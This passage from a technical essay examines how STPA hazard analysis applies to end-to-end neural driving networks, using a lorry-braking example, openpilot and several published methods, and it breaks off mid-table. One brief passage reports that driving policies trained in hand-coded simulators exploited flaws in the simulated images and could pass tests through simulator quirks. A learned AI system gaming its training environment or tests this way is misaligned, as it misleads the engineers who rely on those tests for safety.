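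The second decision can also come from a different speed, but the two causes may produce only slightly different behavior. At 30 m/s, a network that overestimates gaps by half but otherwise follows the stopping formula starts braking at a gap of 60 m. One that estimates gaps correctly but assumes the car can brake at 10.6 m/s² starts at 57.5 m. The car covers that 2.5 m in less than a tenth of a second.

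Further observations only sometimes reveal which reward an agent is pursuing. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity that a second experiment can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) examines two agents that pursue the same reward but differ in how their actions affect the world or in how heavily they discount the future. For one standard class of problem, it proves that their combined behaviour determines the reward, up to a constant, only if those differences meet a certain condition. Otherwise, either no reward fits both agents or infinitely many do.

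Ambiguity is more dangerous when two accounts agree in every test but diverge in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) demonstrates this for an agent that picks the best action according to its internal model of the world. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a condition that blood pressure also influences. Two different internal models match the observed results of both treatments exactly, but their predictions differ if patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Under one model, the first treatment then succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who knows everything about the AI's earlier behaviour therefore cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

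A driving network could have the same problem. It might estimate the distance to a lorry from how wide the lorry looks, assuming a width of 2.5 m, or from where its wheels meet the road. Both methods give the right distance for every lorry of standard width, but a network that relies on width would place a trailer 1.67 m wide at 1.5 times its true distance. Tests with standard lorries could not reveal which method the network uses. Bellot and colleagues derive conditions under which observed behaviour can still rule out some decisions in a new condition, which is more likely when that condition was already common in the observations. This gives the analyst a reason to vary the tests as widely as the hazards require.

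The other two ways to separate the accounts require looking inside the network. One is to check a readable intermediate output. If the network outputs a gap of 60 m when the true gap is 40 m, the misjudged-gap account looks much stronger. Investigators of the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had records of this kind from the test car's perception system. The output is good evidence only if the part of the network that decides on braking uses it. In UniAD, for example, the planner never receives the decoded boxes, so a correct box does not prove that the planner had the correct distance.

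The remaining way to tell the causes apart is to intervene by deliberately changing the network's internal activations, but watching the brakes alone would not be enough. Suppose an engineer located a value that seems to represent the gap and lowered it by a third. The car would then brake at a true gap of 43.3 m whether the network had overestimated the gap or estimated it correctly. An overestimate of 65 m would fall to 43.3 m, and a correct estimate of 43.3 m would fall to 28.9 m, and in each case the car would brake at the lowered estimate. The result would show that the value influences braking, but the engineer would still need separate evidence of the distance it represents.

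### Stale beliefs and slow rules

Memory across camera frames is another reason beliefs can be confused with rules. Suppose glare hides the lorry until the gap is 45 m, and the picture is then perfectly clear. A network that reacted at once would stop with 1.7 m to spare. This network brakes at 35 m, half a second after the lorry appears, and hits it at 10 m/s.

One explanation is that the network's internal estimate was out of date and still represented the lane as clear for half a second after the images showed the lorry. The other is that the network registered the lorry immediately but follows a rule of braking hard only after an obstacle has been present for ten frames (half a second at 20 frames a second). Developers might want such a rule because it stops the car from braking for shadows.

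Both explanations need something inside the network that counts frames, and they differ only in whether the count belongs to the belief or the rule. The formal argument extends to this case. If the network's memory is *s* and each new frame updates it, a second network can store *T(s)*, undo *T* before each update and each decision, and reapply it before storing the result. Given the same frames, the two networks will always issue the same commands.

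The Handbook does not draw a sharp line between flaws in the control algorithm and flaws in the process model either. Leveson and Thomas give the control algorithm two jobs, choosing actions and keeping the process model up to date, and add that it does not matter whether a design separates them. For example, a controller may withhold a command because it assumes an earlier one took effect. The main text treats this as a flaw in the control algorithm, but an appendix treats it as a way for the process model to become wrong. This overlap is harmless in hand-written software, because an engineer can find the faulty line however the flaw is classified. Leveson and Thomas also note that separating the two jobs makes software easier to change and possibly easier to verify, an advantage that an end-to-end network loses.

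Some memory faults remain easy to identify because they begin with an event outside the network. Aircraft collision-avoidance equipment starts up with values suited to an aircraft on the ground, and Leveson and Thomas note that pilots can restart it in flight, when those values may be wrong. Similarly, a driving computer that restarts 50 m from the lorry may have an empty memory. Engineers could find the restart in the log and reproduce it on a test track. A network that takes a single frame at a time, like NVIDIA's in 2016, has no memory that could become outdated.

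### The comparison with human controllers

Defenders of ordinary STPA can reasonably reply that it already analyses pilots, who are just as opaque. Leveson and Thomas assign human controllers four mental models, covering the controlled process, the automation, the environment and other controllers. They draw a person's decision-making and the updating of those models as a single box, on the grounds that separating the two could hide important interactions. Thomas's *Introduction to STPA* (2020) provides parallel templates for machine and human controllers. For a machine, the analyst completes "controller incorrectly believes X because…" or "control algorithm does not enforce Y because…". For a person, the equivalents are an operator who incorrectly believes X and an operator who does not perform Y.

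The reply holds for much of the analyst's work. Before an accident, the analyst uses loss scenarios to suggest safeguards and does not need to know which scenario will turn out to be true. For the lorry, the analyst can write down both the misjudged gap and the late rule, then look for a protection that covers both, such as a separate range sensor that triggers the brakes at 43.3 m. Ascribing beliefs is also a normal way to predict behaviour without access to the mechanism, as Bellot and colleagues observe of people and animals.

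The difficulty is explaining why a process model was wrong. When the controller is a person, the analyst has ways to find out. A driver who brakes late can say "I thought it was further away". An examiner can ask a trainee to estimate a distance without touching the brakes, which tests the estimate separately from the rule for when to brake. Training and written procedures give that rule in advance, in the same metres and seconds that the examiner uses. In the formal argument, this shared language fixes *T*.

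Drivers may misremember, and after a crash they have reasons to give the account that suits them. But an investigator can compare their account with their training records and with what their instruments showed. Alpamayo-R1's written reasoning resembles a driver's account, but information can bypass the text, so its sentence about the lorry may not be the reason the car braked.

Leveson and Thomas write in the Handbook that engineers can check an automated algorithm to make sure it does not wrongly assume its commands took effect, but that this error is harder to rule out in human thinking. That assurance does not extend to end-to-end networks, even though they are automation too. Analysts of human error can also draw on a long-established body of knowledge, and Leveson and Thomas strongly recommend bringing in human-factors experts. Analysts have much less to go on when they list the ways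 a driving network might misread a scene.

In other respects the network is easier to study than a person, because engineers can copy it, read every weight, replay the same half-second to it thousands of times, or change one detail of the image. But whatever they learn about the split applies to the version they studied. Unlike a driver, whose eyesight stays the same after learning to brake earlier, a network retrained to brake earlier can also change how it represents distance.

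## Analysing the network as a single opaque controller

An opaque-controller analysis draws the whole network as one box and describes it only by its inputs and outputs. If no test of the car's behaviour can distinguish a misjudged gap from a rule that acts too late, the analyst can leave the two together. The method has the clear advantage of requiring less from the developer than any alternative, though Kou and colleagues object to single-box diagrams.

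### The procedure, applied to the lorry

The analyst starts by listing the network's control actions, which are the outputs that something else acts on. In the example these include steering, acceleration and the Brake command. A dashboard display of detected vehicles is not a control action unless the driver is supposed to react to it.

The next step is to define the contexts, each of which should be something that a person at the roadside with a tape measure and a speed gun could check. "A lorry is standing in the lane and the road is wet" meets this requirement, but "the network takes the lorry for a bridge" does not. For braking, the most important facts are what is in the lane, the car's speed, the road's grip and the distance to the car behind. Speed and grip determine the latest safe gap, which at 20 m/s is 43.3 m on a dry road and 60 m on a wet one, and at 30 m/s is 90 m and 127.5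 m.

The analyst then checks each context against the four types of unsafe control action and turns each unsafe action found into a constraint. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios that describe the network's inputs, its outputs and the car's behaviour, without guessing what happened inside the network.

| Facts about the road (car at 20 m/s) | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the network | Loss scenario at the boundary |
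|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry standing in the lane, dry surface | Provides Brake after the gap has fallen below 43.3 m | Provide Brake before the gap falls below 43.3 m | Receives adequate images, does not brake in time |
| Same lorry, wet surface | Provides Brake after the gap has fallen below 60 m | Provide Brake before the gap falls below 60 m | Receives adequate images of a wet road, brakes at 43.3 m as if it were dry |
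| Lane clear under a sign gantry, another car 10 m behind | Provides Brake at full strength | Do not provide Brake at full strength | Receives adequate images of an empty lane, brakes anyway |
| Lorry standing in the lane, dry surface, another car 10 m behind | Provides Brake at full strength at 43.3 m | Provide gentle braking (3 m/s²) before the gap falls below 76.7 m | Receives no image of the car behind |

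In the last row, two constraints conflict. Full braking at 43.3 m may cause a collision from behind, and not braking will certainly cause one in front. The analyst can resolve the conflict by requiring the car to brake earlier and more gently. At 3 m/s² the car needs 66.7 m to stop, plus 10 m for the delay, so it has to start braking at 76.7 m. Whether the network can obey this constraint depends on its inputs. If every camera faces forwards, the network has no information about the car behind. The analyst can identify this design flaw without examining the network's internals, and the remedy is a rear sensor.

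The analyst needs to define "adequate" before anyone runs a test. The definition might require that two people viewing the recorded images frame by frame both point out the lorry before the gap reaches 60 m. Any such criterion is somewhat arbitrary, but without one an engineer could blame the camera for every late stop by deciding afterwards that the picture had been a bit dark.

### The case for leaving the box closed

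STPA is well suited to analysing the network as a single controller because it starts with coarse controllers. Leveson and Thomas recommend beginning it during early concept analysis, before the design is settled, and refining it as the design takes shape. The table above would apply equally well to UniAD, a monolithic network or a human driver. A team that has yet to choose an architecture can write the constraints first and check every candidate against them, which is cheaper than discovering during road tests that the car has no rear view.

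The table also remains valid after retraining, even if new training pictures reorganise the inside of the network as they did in Pomerleau's. The constraint to brake before 43.3 m stays correct as long as the car's brakes and delay don't change.

Another, more theoretical argument draws on Leveson and Thomas's criticism of traditional hazard analysis, which divides a system into components, studies each alone and then combines the results. This works only if, among other things, a component behaves the same alone as it does in the whole. There is little reason to expect this of the parts of a jointly trained network, since training adjusted each of them to suit the others. An analyst could reasonably treat such a network as one unit until someone shows that it has distinct parts. The argument is limited, however, because Leveson and Thomas are criticising the practice of calculating a failure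 probability for each component, and STPA itself examines the inside of a controller whenever the design has internal structure to examine.

### When the supplier does not disclose the network

Analysts often have to treat the network as opaque because another company built it and won't explain it. For *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) interviewed 14 automotive safety experts about this situation. The experts averaged 15 years in the car industry and 12 in safety work. Twelve confirmed that carmakers and suppliers do not give each other full technical transparency, and one remarked that full transparency might be possible only in open-source projects.

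Information is also withheld from suppliers. Twelve participants confirmed that a subsystem supplier does not receive the item definition, the document that defines the vehicle function and its boundaries. Eight reported that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios, which they need to compile a complete list of hazards.

Nouri and colleagues propose splitting the analysis between the carmaker and its supplier. The carmaker works at what they call Level 0, where the automated driving system is a black box that issues requests for longitudinal and lateral motion. The carmaker derives requirements from the system's unsafe control actions and passes them to the supplier. The supplier then performs a reduced version, Sub-STPA, in which those requirements replace the losses and hazards of the first step. In the second step, the supplier draws only the elements it delivers and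 treats everything outside them as a controlled process that provides their inputs and accepts their outputs. The last two steps do not change.

In the *STPA Handbook*, analysts replace each coarse box with its contents as the analysis proceeds. Nouri and colleagues argue that this ends in a single flat diagram with no closed boxes, which requires everyone to share their designs. Their version instead keeps the boxes closed and connects the levels through requirements, so an engineer can trace a supplier's software requirement back to an injury the carmaker wants to prevent.

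Eleven of the 14 participants preferred Sub-STPA for a subsystem supplier. The interviewers sensibly did not reveal which method was their own, but the evidence is still thin. All the participants came from Swedish industry, and the interviewers tested their assumptions about secrecy largely with yes/no or multiple-choice questions, so the answers are better evidence of agreement than of what participants would have raised unprompted. The claim that a full analysis takes about four times the effort rests on counting boxes in one hypothetical example, eight against two, and nobody has yet timed a team doing one.

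That example is a camera subsystem that detects objects. With an end-to-end network, the supplier's share runs from the images to the driving command, so it includes deciding when to brake. But the correct moment depends on the car. Suppose the supplier trains its network on the assumption that the brakes achieve 8 m/s². The network brakes at 35 m, and a car that manages only 6 m/s² hits the lorry at 10 m/s. The carmaker therefore has to give the supplier the gap at which to brake, or the braking figures that determine it, because an instruction to "stop for obstacles" would leave the supplier to guess.

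The missing scenario list also does more damage for an end-to-end network than for an object detector. Without the list, the supplier of an object detector will overlook some hazards. The supplier of an end-to-end network also needs it to decide which scenes to train on, so the car may drive badly in scenarios the analysis left out.

### Zimmermann's analysis of openpilot

Open-source software lets an analyst work without these restrictions. Eva Zimmermann applied all four steps of STPA to openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems* (2022), a master's thesis written in German at the University of Stuttgart. Openpilot runs on a small device with cameras and can steer, accelerate and brake a car while the driver supervises. Zimmermann also considered surgical robots, whose makers publish little of their code, and three academic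 driving projects. She chose openpilot because it supported more than 200 car models, it had an active community and its neural networks were public.

Her list of hazards includes losing control of the car, coming too close to other objects, and a driver who is too distracted or sleepy to intervene. One entry, a lost GPS signal, is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, like the burst brake line that the Handbook's definition excludes.

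She drew the control structure at three levels of detail. The coarsest drawing contains the driver, the car, the computer that runs openpilot and an interface device that translates messages between the last two. The middle one divides the software into components:

- *modeld* runs the driving network, which predicts where the car should go and also outputs lane lines, road edges and vehicles ahead;
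- *plannerd* turns these predictions into a steering plan and an acceleration profile for the next few seconds;
- *controlsd* gathers the results and sends commands to the car;
- *dmonitoring* uses a second network, which watches the driver through a cabin camera, and sounds an alert if the driver is not paying attention.

Other components locate the car and adjust the images so that they look alike across car models. The most detailed diagram shows individual variables in the code. Zimmermann had planned to analyse at that level but found the middle one more suitable because it groups the information that passes between components. She reserved the most detailed level for designing monitors and suggested using it only for safety-critical components, since drawing it requires understanding the code. Even this level of detail does not show how the network works internally, because the code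 loads the trained weights and runs them, and reading it shows only the network's inputs and outputs.

Her tables hold 32 unsafe control actions, though the numbering stops at 30 because two numbers appear twice. They cover six control actions: brake, accelerate, steer, alert the driver, provide an acceleration profile and provide a steering plan. The braking entries show how easily contexts become vague. In one, *controlsd* does not command braking although braking would prevent a violation of the minimum distance to another object. This is true, but it restates the hazard and omits the speed, the gap and the road surface, so an engineer could not turn it into a test. The entry for braking too late applies when braking "would violate" the minimum distance, which makes sense for a car close behind but not for a lorry ahead. Describing the road situation concretely would have exposed this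 mistake.

The fourth step produced 19 loss scenarios. Seven are hardware faults, such as a defective cable or brake unit. Six concern the driver alert, which may sound for an attentive driver or stay silent for an inattentive one. These six describe what happens after the wrong decision, but not why the network misjudged the driver. The other six concern the planner, whose output may be missing, late or cut off for reasons such as calculation delays and defective cables.

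None of the 19 scenarios covers a plan that arrives on time but is wrong. For example, if openpilot's network had failed to register the standing lorry, the planner could have promptly delivered a profile that kept the car at 20 m/s. People worry most about this kind of failure in a learned driver.

### The difficulties she reports

Zimmermann concludes that STPA finds obvious, generic weaknesses in neural networks but is unsuitable for checking whether errors occur inside a network. She lists six difficulties, which vary in seriousness.

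Two of her points concern training. A network's errors depend on how developers trained it, and its behaviour can change over time in ways that do not lead directly to a loss scenario. In her conclusion, she links this change to modified training data. In an openpilot car, the new behaviour would then arrive in a software update, and an analyst could repeat the boundary tests for each update.

Another difficulty is that nobody can estimate how often a loss scenario will occur without data on the network's accuracy. STPA is not meant to provide this estimate, and Leveson and Thomas object to calculating failure probabilities for software at all, because doing so treats software faults as random events. The estimate Zimmermann asks for would be useful, but it has to come from testing.

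Her remaining points reinforce one another. A network that depends on several inputs may force the analyst to work at the level of individual variables and data streams. There are so many possible loss scenarios that any list is probably incomplete. It is also hard to derive, from single scenarios, constraints that cover everything the network must do. These points fairly describe what happens when an analyst tries to write scenarios about the inside of an opaque network.

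### Her three remedies

Zimmermann discusses three extensions of STPA and leaves their evaluation to future work.

The first approach combines STPA with two car-industry safety standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functions that fall short without malfunctioning. Following a proposal by Acar Celik and colleagues, the analyst writes each network scenario as a chain in which a triggering condition, such as heavy rain, combines with a weakness in the network to produce a wrong output, which leads to the loss scenario. For openpilot, Zimmermann starts from the requirement that the network reliably recognise the car ahead in bad weather. The concern is then that the network is brittle, which a robustness measure would test. She considers the approach close to industrial practice but very theoretical, since someone still has to implement the measures.

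In her second remedy, a monitoring system built from the STPA results would catch unsafe commands while the car is driving.

Her third is a black-box assessment, which she takes from a 2020 study by Norden and colleagues. They adapted openpilot to run in a driving simulator and estimated how often it got into dangerous situations, including collisions. Such events are so rare that ordinary random sampling would spend most runs on uneventful driving, so they used importance sampling, which draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Each simulation lasted up to ten seconds at an average of about 72 km/h, and about one in 10,000 produced a dangerous situation. A car travels 200 m in ten seconds at that speed, so the rate corresponds to about one dangerous situation in 2,000 km.

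Zimmermann compares the rate of dangerous situations in the simulator with Waymo's 2018 figure of one driver takeover per 11,017 miles and concludes that openpilot needs intervention nine to ten times as often. The comparison is invalid because dangerous situations in a simulator are not equivalent to takeovers on real roads. She also reports comma.ai's statement that drivers took over about once an hour in 2018. At 72 km/h, that is once every 72 km, almost 28 times as often as dangerous situations occurred in the simulator.

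The grouping of failures is more useful to a hazard analyst than the overall rate. Norden and colleagues reduced the simulated conditions to two main dimensions, weather and relative speed, and found four clusters:

| | Low relative speed | High relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | Cluster 1 | Cluster 3 |
| Rain | Cluster 2 | Cluster 4 |

Failures were about twice as common in rain as in sunshine. The car tended to scrape other objects at low relative speed and collide with them at high relative speed. In one type of failure, glare shifted the position that the software assigned to the car in front, and the planner kept accelerating as a result. An analyst could turn this directly into a loss scenario that Zimmermann's list lacks. The study is limited for STPA because it left out the radar and the driver monitoring, so its failure rate does not describe the product people had in their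 cars.

### What has changed in openpilot since

Zimmermann's drawing is now out of date. In 2022 a conventional optimiser sat between the driving network and the commands, and calculated how to follow the path that the network predicted a human would drive. comma.ai's release notes *openpilot 0.10* (2025) report that the company has removed this optimiser for steering, and for speed in Experimental mode, one of the two modes a driver can choose. In the other, Chill mode, a hand-written rule for following the vehicle ahead still controlled the speed.

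According to *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai trained the next driving policy entirely inside a learned simulator, a large network that generates driving video in response to the policy's actions. The policy is a small network that takes the past two seconds as input, at five frames a second. Lane lines, road edges and vehicles ahead are now used only for display, except that a fallback still uses the vehicle ahead.

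In Experimental mode, the eight unsafe control actions that Zimmermann assigned to the planner therefore describe the network's own output. Her entries for braking, accelerating and steering can stay unchanged because they concern what the car does. This is good evidence that an analysis treating the controller as a closed box remains valid when the software inside changes. The change also makes some causes harder to find. In 2022 an investigator could look up where the software had placed the car in front. If the car now follows too closely in Experimental mode, the displayed position of the car in front may not have influenced the network's output.

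### When the analysis stops at "the output was wrong"

The first row of the braking table shows the weakness of the method. The network receives adequate images but does not brake in time. Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to explain why, but the analyst cannot without looking inside the network. The analyst can write only that the network's output was wrong, which restates UCA-1. The matching constraint, that the network must brake before 43.3 m, has been in the table since the third step. The only recommendation left is to add more training images of standing lorries.

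In the Handbook's aircraft brake example, by contrast, an engineer could correct one specific inference, that a momentary zero wheel speed meant the aircraft had stopped. A recommendation to collect "more data" does not specify which images or how many, and it gives no reason to think that a shortage of images was the problem.

comma.ai's experience shows how far off the recommendation can be. When the company taught its network to detect the vehicle ahead, a filter discarded 78% of low-speed frames. Changing the filter cut this to 52%, and *openpilot 0.10* reports significantly better detection of stopped cars. The usable share rose from 22% to 48%. To get the same number of frames through the old filter, comma.ai would have had to collect about 2.2 times as much low-speed driving, when the footage it needed was already on its disks.

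An even more awkward case comes from the same company, whose earlier models did not reliably settle on a reasonable motorway speed. *openpilot 0.11* attributes this to the old simulator, which could reproduce only small departures from the recorded speed, so the model saw too few examples of slowing down or speeding up to the right speed. Running more recordings through that simulator would not have removed this limitation. In both cases the cause lay in the training process, which an opaque-controller analysis leaves out of its diagram unless the analyst also draws the developers as a controller.

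STPA still yields good recommendations about everything around the network, such as the rear sensor. It has trouble only with scenarios in which the network's inputs were fine.

### Dividing the contexts more finely

The analyst can recover part of what is missing by splitting the contexts and testing the network in each, because an overall success rate can hide failures in a rare context. If low sun accounts for 2% of all approaches to a standing lorry and the network never stops in those approaches, its overall success rate can still be 98%. Separating the results by lighting reveals the failure.

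The pattern of failures then narrows the search. Late stops only in low sun point towards the camera, and the analyst should check whether those images were adequate. Late stops in all light, but only for standing vehicles, point towards the training data or the way the developers filtered it. The pattern does not show whether the network misjudged the gap or learned to brake too late, but it lets the analyst replace a request for "more data" with a specific task, such as checking how many frames of standing vehicles the filter kept.

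comma.ai tested its change of filter in this way. It simulated 25 approaches to a stopped car at various speeds and recorded how confidently the network reported a vehicle ahead. For the motorway problem it started the simulated car on an empty road at different speeds and watched where the speed settled. Each test covers one narrow context, and an engineer can repeat it for every new model.

Thorough coverage takes more simulation. Suppose the analyst distinguishes four speeds, three kinds of light, wet and dry roads, five types of obstacle, and whether a car is close behind. That makes 240 contexts. To claim with 95% confidence that the network fails in fewer than 1% of approaches in a given context, the analyst needs about 300 independent runs there without a failure. Covering all 240 contexts takes 72,000 runs, or 200 hours of simulated driving at ten seconds each, which is feasible.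 Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 multiplies the work by a hundred, to 20,000 hours. Twenty-five runs drawn at random from one context, all successful, would only rule out failure rates above about 11%.

The choice of contexts depends on what somebody thought to vary. Zimmermann suggests using STPA to identify situations to test in simulation, and using the simulated failures to identify new loss scenarios. Clusters like those of Norden and colleagues help because an algorithm searches for the dangerous conditions and can find combinations the analyst would not have written down. However, it cannot find a condition that the simulator does not reproduce.

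comma.ai reports that policies trained in its hand-coded simulators learned to exploit flaws in the simulated images. A network could likewise pass a braking test by relying on a quirk of the simulator that real roads lack. It is safer to test in a different simulator from the one used for training, as comma.ai did with its 25 approaches, and to repeat a sample of the runs on a test track. When developers retrain the network, they can reuse the contexts, but they need to repeat the 72,000 runs for each release.

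## Dividing the network into conceptual parts

An analyst who wants a more specific explanation than "the output was wrong" has to divide the network into parts. The parts can follow the jobs of a driving system, the layers of the network, or the software elements that its developers assembled. Researchers have published a worked example of each. In all three, they took the parts from a design diagram or from general ideas about driving, and did not check whether the parts match the internals of a trained network.

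### By functional module

Kou and colleagues apply their method, UniSTPA, to Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 3 highway function. At this level, the car drives itself in set conditions and the driver must take over on request. UniSTPA covers only modular end-to-end models. The model in the example has three parts: perception, navigation, and a joint part for prediction and planning.

The losses are injury, damage to the car, traffic violations or disruption, and a decline in users' trust. The six hazards are a wrong lane position, too little distance from other road users, an unreasonable trajectory, driving outside the intended conditions, a wrong response to traffic signals, and a failed handover to the driver.

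The control structure covers five stages of the system's life cycle, from designing the training scenes to driving on the road. Kou and colleagues list 14 representative unsafe control actions.

| Stage | Unsafe control actions | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | The training scenes omit vehicles weaving across each other at motorway ramps |
| Data preparation | 3 | The map lacks temporary speed limits at roadworks |
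| Closed-loop training | 4 | The prediction and planning part misjudges other drivers' intention to change lanes |
| Verification | 2 | The evaluator scores emergency manoeuvres too highly |
| Deployment | 3 | The car does not ask the driver to take over when it leaves its intended conditions |

Kou and colleagues say they will open the black box, but their analysis includes the three modules only as things that developers train. For perception, the control action is "perception module training", and the unsafe version is insufficient detection of small obstacles. Because developers perform the training, the perception module is the controlled process in that loop, not a controller.

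The three deployment entries concern safety thresholds that are too lenient, a delay in carrying out emergency commands, and the missing request to the driver, and none involves a module. Kou and colleagues write that the control structure at this stage matches a conventional vehicle's, with the end-to-end model as the controller. So when the car approaches the lorry, their drawing has one controller box, as in the opaque-controller analysis.

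Some entries also need rewriting before an engineer could use them. "Insufficient detection of small obstacles" describes a result. In the Handbook's form, the perception entry might read, "The developers release the network for road use while it still misses fallen cargo at 100 m." This version names a controller and an action, so an engineer can turn it into a constraint on the release decision. It also makes clear that the developers need feedback on detection rates by object size and distance.

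A module-level analysis of the moving car would have to apply the four types of unsafe control action to a connection between modules inside the network. In UniAD, for example, an analyst could apply them to the information about tracked vehicles passed to the planner.

| Type | What tracking passes on about the lorry | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Nothing | The planner may still react, because it also receives the overhead grid |
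| Given wrongly | A gap of 65 m when the true gap is 43.3 m | The planner brakes too late |
| Mistimed | The first sign of the lorry at 40 m | The car hits the lorry even if the planner reacts at once |
| Wrong duration | The lorry, until glare hides it, and then nothing | The planner releases the brakes |

This table is more useful than a single row for "brakes too late" because each row suggests a different safeguard. For the last row, the safeguard is a rule about how long to keep a hidden vehicle in memory, and an engineer can find UniAD's rule in its code. But the second row depends on the assumption that the planner reads a distance from the query as a person would read it from a list, and only an experiment can establish that.

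One of the causes Kou and colleagues suggest does arise between modules, where delays in passing information could leave the planner with outdated predictions. If the modules run one after another in a single program, such a delay is part of the network's total processing time. It becomes a separate cause when the modules run at different rates, for example if the planner updates 20 times a second and tracking only 10 times. In that case, time stamps would reveal the delay.

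### Causes in the training data and the objective

The development stages are the stronger part of UniSTPA because engineers can inspect what they contain. Kou and colleagues trace the poor prediction of lane changes to the delays, too few complex lane changes in the data, a model too simple to pick up early signs of a lane change, and a training loss that gives lane-change prediction too little weight. Each cause leads to a requirement, such as adding scenes or redesigning the loss. They also note that the objective for the whole model may favour efficient cruising over safe merging at ramps.

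A small example shows how an objective of this kind could make the car brake late for the lorry. Suppose the training procedure charges 1 point whenever the car brakes hard for a sign gantry and *c* points whenever it fails to brake for a real lorry. The camera delivers an ambiguous image that shows a lorry with probability *p*. A network that has learned to keep its expected penalty as low as possible brakes when

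$$c\,p > 1 - p.$$

With a penalty of 20 points, the controller brakes once the probability of a lorry exceeds 4.8%. With a penalty of 2 points, it waits until the probability exceeds 33%, which may take another second of driving towards the lorry.

The training data affect the decision through *p*. If gantries outnumber lorries by 100 to 1 among training images that look like this one, the network learns that *p* is about 1% and does not brake, even with a penalty of 20. The developers could produce the same braking on this image either by raising the penalty above 100 or by adding lorry images until there are fewer than 20 gantries for each lorry.

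An engineer cannot tell from the car's behaviour whether the data or the objective was at fault, just as they cannot tell a misjudged gap from a rule that acts too late. But unlike the gap estimate and the rule, the data and the objective exist outside the network. The engineer can read the penalty in the training program, count the images, and compare them with real roads to determine which to change. If gantries outnumber standing lorries by 100 to 1 in similar views on the road, the data were accurate and the penalty was too low.

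A network trained to imitate recorded drivers has no explicit penalty for late braking, so the same trade-off is hidden in the choice of recordings. An analyst can still find out from the developers how they chose the recordings, but can't expect to extract a braking rule from a monolithic network.

STPA can cover system development as well as operation, since Leveson's 2011 book already includes a control structure for each. Kou and colleagues claim that traditional STPA, with its focus on operation, would have missed most of their 14 entries. That is true if the analyst models only the car in operation.

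### By layer

Qi and colleagues surveyed work that combined STPA with learning systems. They searched titles and abstracts, narrowed 144 papers to 59, and kept 31, published between 2015 and 2023. According to their table, 29 of the 31 modelled only the system in operation, and two also modelled its development. Seventeen modified STPA, usually by combining it with another technique such as fault trees or security analysis. None of the studies divided the system into parts smaller than a whole hardware or software component.

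Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA in 2023 to fill both gaps. It adds control loops for the stages of development and represents the network's layers as separate functions. Their example is the learned emergency brake, a deep Q-network, named for its estimates of future reward, which are called Q-values.

They list five unsafe control actions, which are not all the same kind of thing.

| Entry | Content | Who or what acts | Where it belongs in STPA |
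|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The reward function is incomplete | The developers | Unsafe control action in development |
| UCA-2 | A training setting is wrong | The developers | Unsafe control action in development |
| UCA-3 | The learned brake does not provide the correct signal | The learned brake | Unsafe control action in operation |
| UCA-4 | The kernel size or stride is too large | Nothing, while the car is driving | Cause of UCA-3 |
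| UCA-5 | The estimated and true highest Q-values differ | Nothing, while the car is driving | Cause of UCA-3 |

UCA-4 concerns a convolutional layer, which slides a small window across its input. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves at each step. A developer fixes both before training, and they stay the same for every scene the car meets. The entry therefore has no context that would separate a safe case from an unsafe one, and a kernel size cannot be provided too late or stopped too soon. It is a design fault that should be listed as a cause of unsafe control actions. Qi and colleagues partly concede this when they explain that the faults in UCA-4 and UCA-5 can cause the network to give wrong signals.

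An analyst could fix UCA-4 by making the developers the controller: "The developers choose a stride so large that the network cannot distinguish a 60 m gap from a 43.3 m gap." But then the layer no longer acts on anything, so drawing it as a box does not help the search for unsafe control actions. The box may still help in the fourth step of STPA, when the analyst looks for causes.

The column determines which constraint the analyst writes. A constraint such as "the kernel must not be too large" gives an engineer no number to work with. Treating the stride as a possible cause of late braking leads the analyst to ask what the layer has to preserve, which is a better question.

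Suppose a camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, and its lens makes a height in pixels equal to 1,600 times the real height divided by the distance. The lorry's wheels meet the road 40 pixels below the horizon when the gap is 60 m, and 55 pixels below it when the gap is 43.3 m. If the strides of several layers have reduced the image to cells 32 pixels high, both positions can fall in the same cell. A layer that stored only "wheels here" for each cell would then store the same thing for a comfortable gap of 60 m as for the last safe moment, at 43.3 m.

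Real layers store many numbers per cell, and some can record where in the cell the wheels are, so a stride that looks too large may do no harm. Engineers can check by moving the lorry 15 pixels in a test image and seeing whether the output changes. This test is more useful than a limit on kernel size. Qi and colleagues also say that a larger kernel extracts less information, but this depends on the stride, because a wide window that moves one pixel at a time still covers every position.

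UCA-5 has a different problem, because a gap between estimated and true Q-values is often harmless. Suppose the true values are −5 for braking and −20 for carrying on. If the estimates are −8 and −18, they are wrong but the car still brakes. If they are −12 and −11, it carries on. The condition to prevent is a higher estimate for carrying on than for braking when a lorry is in the lane.

Qi and colleagues give four causes for UCA-5: poor generalisation, difficulty balancing exploration against known good actions, a need for too many training samples, and rewards that arrive too rarely. Their four requirements are standard advice for training such a network. One is to replay past experience, although their diagram already includes a replay buffer.

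The drawing contains a hazard that the list leaves out. Qi and colleagues write that the output layer selects the brake signal according to the exploration policy, which sometimes tries an action other than the best one to learn from it. This is useful in training, but if developers left it on in the car, with a random action 1% of the time and 20 decisions a second, the controller would choose a random brake signal about once every five seconds. An analyst could find this hazard without drawing the convolutional layers, by asking what comes between the network's estimates and the actuator.

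### By architectural element

In HySAFE-AI, Pitale and colleagues divide their reference design into software elements, such as the encoder, the part that removes noise from internal values, and the trajectory planner. These elements have an advantage over modules and layers because an engineer can find each one in the program and replace it. The paper uses an adapted form of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) instead of STPA. In FMEA, the analyst lists each element, the ways it can fail and the effects, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number.

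Standard FMEA comes with guidewords such as "incorrect value" and "missing value". Pitale and colleagues connect each guideword to a general failure of AI models and then to its appearance on the road. "Incorrect value" becomes hallucination, for example, and hallucination becomes a phantom pedestrian on a highway. Their table has eight rows, six of which are:

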